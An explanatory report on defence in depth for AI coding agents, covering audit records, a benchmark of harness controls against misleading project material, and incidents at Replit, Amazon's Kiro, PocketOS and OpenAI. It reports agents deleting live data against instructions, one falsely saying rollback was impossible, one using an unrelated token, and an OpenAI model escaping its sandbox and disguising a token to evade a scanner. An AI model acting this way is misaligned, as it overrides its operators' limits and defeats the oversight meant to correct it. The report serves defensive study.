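A company could delete prompts and tool results after 90 days and keep approvals, versions and hashes for several years. If it stores the text separately from the hash chain, it can delete the text without breaking the chain. A plain hash may still reveal short text, since someone could hash likely phrases until one matches. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this.

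Employees should know what the company records and who may read it. If managers use prompts to judge performance, people may move their work to tools that the company doesn't log.

### A record for the payments migration

Wang and Liu say a company should be able to trace why a change exists, who authorised it, what it altered, how the team verified it, what happened in operation and who accepted the remaining risk. The invented record below contains this information for the payments migration. Several of its fields come from Zabolotnii's contract, including the versions, the input hash and the review outcome. The harness, CI, the approval system and the deployment service each write their own part, and the run number links the parts.

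| Field | Entry from December | Question it answers in June |
|---|---|---|
| Run | run-4471 | Which session produced the change? |
| Request | "Stop the timeouts", from user 218 | Why does the migration exist, and who asked for it? |
| Identity | Coding agent acting for user 218 | Whose access did the agent use? |
| Versions | Model, harness and policy versions | Did a later update change the agent or its rules? |
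| Environment | Image digest and lock-file hash | Can the team recreate the tests? |
| Material read | Hashes of three log results, with the text deleted after 90 days | Does a surviving copy match what the agent read? |
| Policy decisions | Registry download denied; live migration referred to the owner | What did the agent try, and which rules applied? |
| Change | Commit and script hashes | Exactly what did the agent propose? |
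| Checks | Tests passed; a trial on a copy lost no rows and locked the table for 40 seconds | What did the approver know about the risks? |
| Approval | User 97, for `database-owners`, approved that commit | Who accepted the remaining risk? |
| Catalogue version | Entry last changed in August | Why did the platform ask that team? |
| Program | Hash and build attestation for the retry code | Did the approved source produce the running program? |
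| Execution | The deployment service ran the script once, at 18:05 | When did the database change, and did the script run twice? |
| Outcome | Fewer timeouts and no duplicate charges in the first day | Did the fix work at first? |
| Integrity | Previous entry's hash and a signature | Has anyone altered the record since? |

In June, the ledger team finds that its year-end export is missing some payments. The record shows that the migration started at 18:05, and the export's log shows the export was reading the same table at that moment. The script's hash matches the approved version, so nobody had changed the script after the approval. But the catalogue entry dates from August, before the ledger team took over the database, so the platform had sent its request to the wrong team.

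The investigators can establish all of this without running the model again. However, they can no longer find out which log line led the agent to propose a migration, because the company deleted the text in March. The company could keep that text for a year when a change needs an owner's approval, but it would then hold customers' details for longer.

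## What tests and incidents show about the controls together

The migration that damaged the ledger team's export had passed a policy check, a trial on a copy and a review by a named owner. The platform used the service catalogue both to choose that owner and to decide which teams to warn, so one out-of-date entry made both the review and the warning fail.

Companies combine controls, an approach engineers call defence in depth, because every control misses some dangerous actions. An action does harm only if it gets past all of them, so each additional control should leave fewer that do. How much this helps depends on whether the controls fail independently, an assumption people seldom state. Independence means that when one control misses an action, the next is no more likely than usual to miss it too.

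### The arithmetic of independence

For two checks, A and B, the share of dangerous actions that get past both is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose two checks, A and B, each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If B misses exactly the same actions as A, both miss 0.10 × 1 = 10%, and the second check adds nothing. The combined miss rate can also be lower than 1% if each check tends to catch what the other misses. For example, a network block and a rule against deleting tables catch different kinds of harm.

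Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows that two real checks can be far from independent. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have refused about 16 of those 116 if the two checks had been independent, but they refused only six.

Repeated attempts also weaken a check. If it misses 7% of dangerous attempts, as auto mode's reviewer did after Apollo Research's tests, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%. Stopping the agent after three attempts reduces this to about 20%. Both figures are correct only if each attempt has an independent 7% chance of getting through. Repeating a command doesn't help against a fixed rule, which gives the same answer every time. An agent that learns from each refusal may get through more often than calculated.

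### Nine controls in six products

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reported how much individual controls help in real coding agents. It tested Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, GitHub Copilot and gptme on 23 tasks. The agent could complete each task safely, but the project's files, tools or outside services contained misleading material that steered it towards something the user hadn't authorised.

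Zhu and colleagues tested six products, all using the same model, GLM-5.2. They switched one control on or off at a time, kept the other settings fixed and ran each combination ten times. After each run, programs checked whether the agent had done the required work and whether the unauthorised effects had occurred.

The table gives the share of checks that were positive, first without the control and then with it. One task can have several checks, so these aren't shares of tasks.

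| Control | Products compared | Required work done | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviewer answers approval requests | 6 | 95.4% → 77.1% | 95.6% → 29.2% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |
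| Limits on file paths | 4 | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 6 | 73.3% → 73.9% | 82.2% → 54.2% |
| Marking the project as untrusted | 5 | 100% → 80.0% | 75.3% → 40.3% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 85.0% → 83.1% | 26.7% → 23.3% |

The top row compares a model reviewer with automatic approval of every request. Claude Code's auto mode differs from automatic approval because it has its own reviewer.

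Network isolation prevented almost all the harm, but the agents passed 162 fewer checks on their required work. All but one of those checks needed the network, and the agents' code was about as good as before. One task required the agent to install a dependency from a package registry. With Claude Code, isolation blocked both the installation and an unauthorised upload during it.

Read-only mode prevented even more work, mostly because the tasks required lasting changes. Marking a project as untrusted prevented no work in four of the five products. The entire loss came from the fifth, Gemini CLI, which refused to start in all 40 runs.

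The list of forbidden commands improved the work slightly. Without it, some agents copied a signing key into a report they were supposed to deliver, which spoiled the report. But the whole improvement came from one of the two tasks, because in the other no attack succeeded even without the list.

A control that works in one product may give little or no protection in another, and averages hide these differences. Limits on file paths reduced unauthorised effects from 100% to zero in Codex but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. Codex enforces its limit with an operating-system sandbox that also covers any process a command starts, which may explain some of the difference.

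Limits on MCP tools worked well when they removed the tool that could do the harm. Of the 195 unauthorised effects that remained, 185 came from a single task in which the agent could still alter protected records with the tools it kept.

Lists of allowed commands left gaps because, as the section on policy explained, a permitted program can do what a forbidden one does. In one run, Qwen Code blocked a forbidden program, but the agent then started it through a permitted one and did all the required work and all the harm. In another run, the agent completed the same task without the forbidden program, so the task did not require it.

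With the model reviewer on, 81.7% of the unauthorised effects still occurred in Codex, compared with none in Qwen Code. Codex asks for approval only when an action has to leave its sandbox, so the reviewer may have seen few of the harmful actions. In Qwen Code, the reviewer also reduced the share of required work done from 94.6% to 50.0%.

These results can't be used to rank the controls, because Zhu and colleagues built separate tasks for each one. They built only two to four tasks per control, and running a task ten times doesn't make it more representative. Other models might resist the misleading material better than GLM-5.2 did.

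The benchmark also does not test whether the layers fail independently. That would require running the same tasks with neither of two controls, with each alone, and with both. Multiplying the remaining percentages from two rows of the table would be meaningless because the rows describe different attacks.

A layer also has to be turned on to provide protection. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 products, 400 combinations in all. They confirmed 205 implementations, 109 of which were off until a user enabled them. For the closed-source products, they couldn't determine from the available evidence whether the mechanism was present in 69 of 130 cases. A company that counts its layers from a product's feature list may include some that aren't running.

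### Replit, Kiro and PocketOS

Three widely reported failures show what can happen when several controls are missing at once.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts software development in the browser. The agent could write to the app's live database. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but by his account it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't dispute the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

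**Kiro, December 2025.** An AWS engineer asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a small bug in Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Kiro had the engineer's operator-level access, and no second person had to review its changes to production. It deleted the whole environment to rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours in one of the mainland China regions. This account comes from Docker's summary of a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter.

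Amazon disputed this interpretation, calling the disruption "an extremely limited event" and blaming a misconfigured role. It said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and denied the report of a second outage involving another of its AI tools. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access, a separate measure from the sign-off rule it later denied. Docker treats this as a sign that the agent was the problem, but the measure also fits Amazon's account, because a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake too.

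**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the failure in a public post. Cursor, an AI code editor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

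PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but Railway's system accepted it for every kind of operation. The deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and partly blames Railway for the lost backups. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that such a deletion should not be possible.

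NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) reports that PocketOS's rental-company customers had no booking records when drivers arrived on Saturday morning. PocketOS had a full backup from three months earlier, and staff began to reconstruct later bookings from payment logs, calendars and emails. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered, according to Financial Express.

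Much of the coverage quoted a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The agent wrote it after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. People can, however, check that the token had excessive authority and where the backups were stored.

| Control | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Development work used the live database. | The agent worked directly on production. | The agent could reach the live system from a test task. |
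| Permission | The agent could delete live records. | The agent had the engineer's broad access. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. | A token for domain names could delete storage. |
| Policy | The ban on changes was only an instruction. | No rule stopped the deletion of the environment. | The rule against destructive commands was only an instruction. |
| Approval | The deletion went ahead without Lemkin's agreement. | Nobody else had to agree. | The provider asked for no confirmation. |
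| Recovery | A rollback restored the data. | The service was down for 13 hours. | The newest backups were in the deleted volume. The data came back later. |

Most of these layers didn't exist or existed only as text for the model to read, so few of them failed by chance. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how well a complete set of controls works, but they show how one weakness can defeat several layers. At PocketOS, a single token let the agent bypass both the boundary of the test environment and the limits on its own credentials. The backups were nominally a separate layer, but deleting the volume would always destroy them too.

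### What incident lists leave out

Docker counts at least ten public incidents involving six AI coding tools between October 2024 and February 2026. That count can't be turned into a rate without the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. Docker also has a commercial reason to choose cases that a sandbox would have contained.

Lists of AI agent incidents tend to overrepresent sudden deletions, which are easy to notice and make good stories. If an agent slowly leaks customers' details, or writes retry code that occasionally charges someone twice, the company may never connect the harm to the agent. The lists also leave out most of the dangerous actions that a control stopped, so they show controls failing far more often than working.

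Whether and when an incident becomes public also depends on who was affected. Crane could publish his account the day after the deletion. The Kiro outage became public two months later, and only because people inside or close to Amazon spoke to a newspaper. Other large companies have presumably had failures that nobody outside has heard about.

Early reports of an incident can also remain in circulation after they are corrected. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss". A researcher who used such summaries to count cases of data loss could include PocketOS, even though the company recovered its data.

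Rising counts are just as hard to interpret. Docker cites a UK AI Security Institute study that found nearly 700 cases of AI misbehaviour and a roughly fivefold rise between October 2025 and March 2026. If people used agents five times as much by the end of that period, the rate per session would have stayed the same.

### The model that OpenAI paused

An incident at OpenAI is more informative about layered controls, because some controls were in place and the model got around them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model that can work on one problem for a very long time.

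OpenAI had given the model a public contest in which participants train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to open a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up when they were blocked. After about an hour, this model found a flaw in the sandbox and opened the pull request in the public repository.

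OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cited it.

In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token. The model disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and its output explicitly gave this as the purpose. OpenAI concluded, as Tallam did, that checks on single actions can miss a harmful sequence. Several such checks may look like separate layers but all have this same weakness.

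OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, because poor retention had contributed to the failures. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

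The monitor is more likely to catch what checks on single actions miss, because it uses different information. OpenAI tested it by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but OpenAI gives no figures. It judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. If that machine had been running a payments service, the team responsible for the service might have rated the miss as more severe.

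The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details. But he argues that monitoring can't be a lasting answer if the model will still break its restrictions whenever this helps it finish a task, because it will get better at breaking them. OpenAI also retrained the model, but it is hard to tell from a few weeks of limited use whether this removed the tendency or only the known examples of it.

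Also in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Gold reported in *What went wrong* (2026).

### Ordinary failures, or a different kind of user

Amazon replied that the Kiro outage could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, which would make it an ordinary access-control failure. This explanation fits all three deletions. For example, a faulty script with the PocketOS token could have deleted the same volume. The remedies also long predate coding agents: narrow permissions, separate test databases, a second approver and backups kept elsewhere.

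Others think capable agents need stronger boundaries than human users do. Docker argues that an engineer with Kiro's access would be unlikely to delete the environment to fix a small bug, and would probably have talked to a colleague first. Fatigue and the risk of losing their jobs also limit what people do with their access. Many companies give employees more access than they need, often without incident because nobody has a reason to use the excess. An agent that searches unrelated files for a credential is much more likely to find and use it.

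The disagreement is about whether a person with the same access would have done the same thing. Nobody can rerun the Kiro or PocketOS incidents with a human engineer to find out. OpenAI's contest offers a partial comparison, but only between models. By OpenAI's account, earlier models stopped when they met the sandbox's restrictions, while the new one kept looking for a way out and escaped through a flaw in the sandbox.

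Ordinary access control is therefore the right place to start, since it would probably have prevented the three deletions or greatly reduced the damage. It may not be enough for more persistent models. A sandbox that contained one model may not contain a newer one, so companies should retest their sandboxes when they change models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* likewise says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gold that companies should isolate test models more aggressively, even if engineers have to travel to a data centre to connect to them. She also wants companies to be able to cut off a model's network access by hand. Her advice concerns tests of dangerous abilities. Working on site would be excessive for a team fixing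 payment timeouts, but almost any team would find a manual way to disconnect an agent useful.

Stronger boundaries still can't prevent harm inside them, such as a fault in code that the agent is allowed to edit. OpenAI relies on training and alignment to address this kind of harm. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold that models consider the consequences of their actions only if they are trained to.

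Training and a sandbox look like independent layers, because one shapes the model and the other is part of the operating system. But a model whose training has failed may be the one that searches for a flaw in the sandbox. For harm outside the sandbox, the calculation is:

P(harm) = P(training fails) × P(sandbox fails, given that training failed)

If a company's models have never tried to escape the sandbox, even years of safe use provide little evidence of how likely it is to stop one that does try. To estimate that, the company has to run the sandbox on an isolated machine and assign a capable agent to break out of it.
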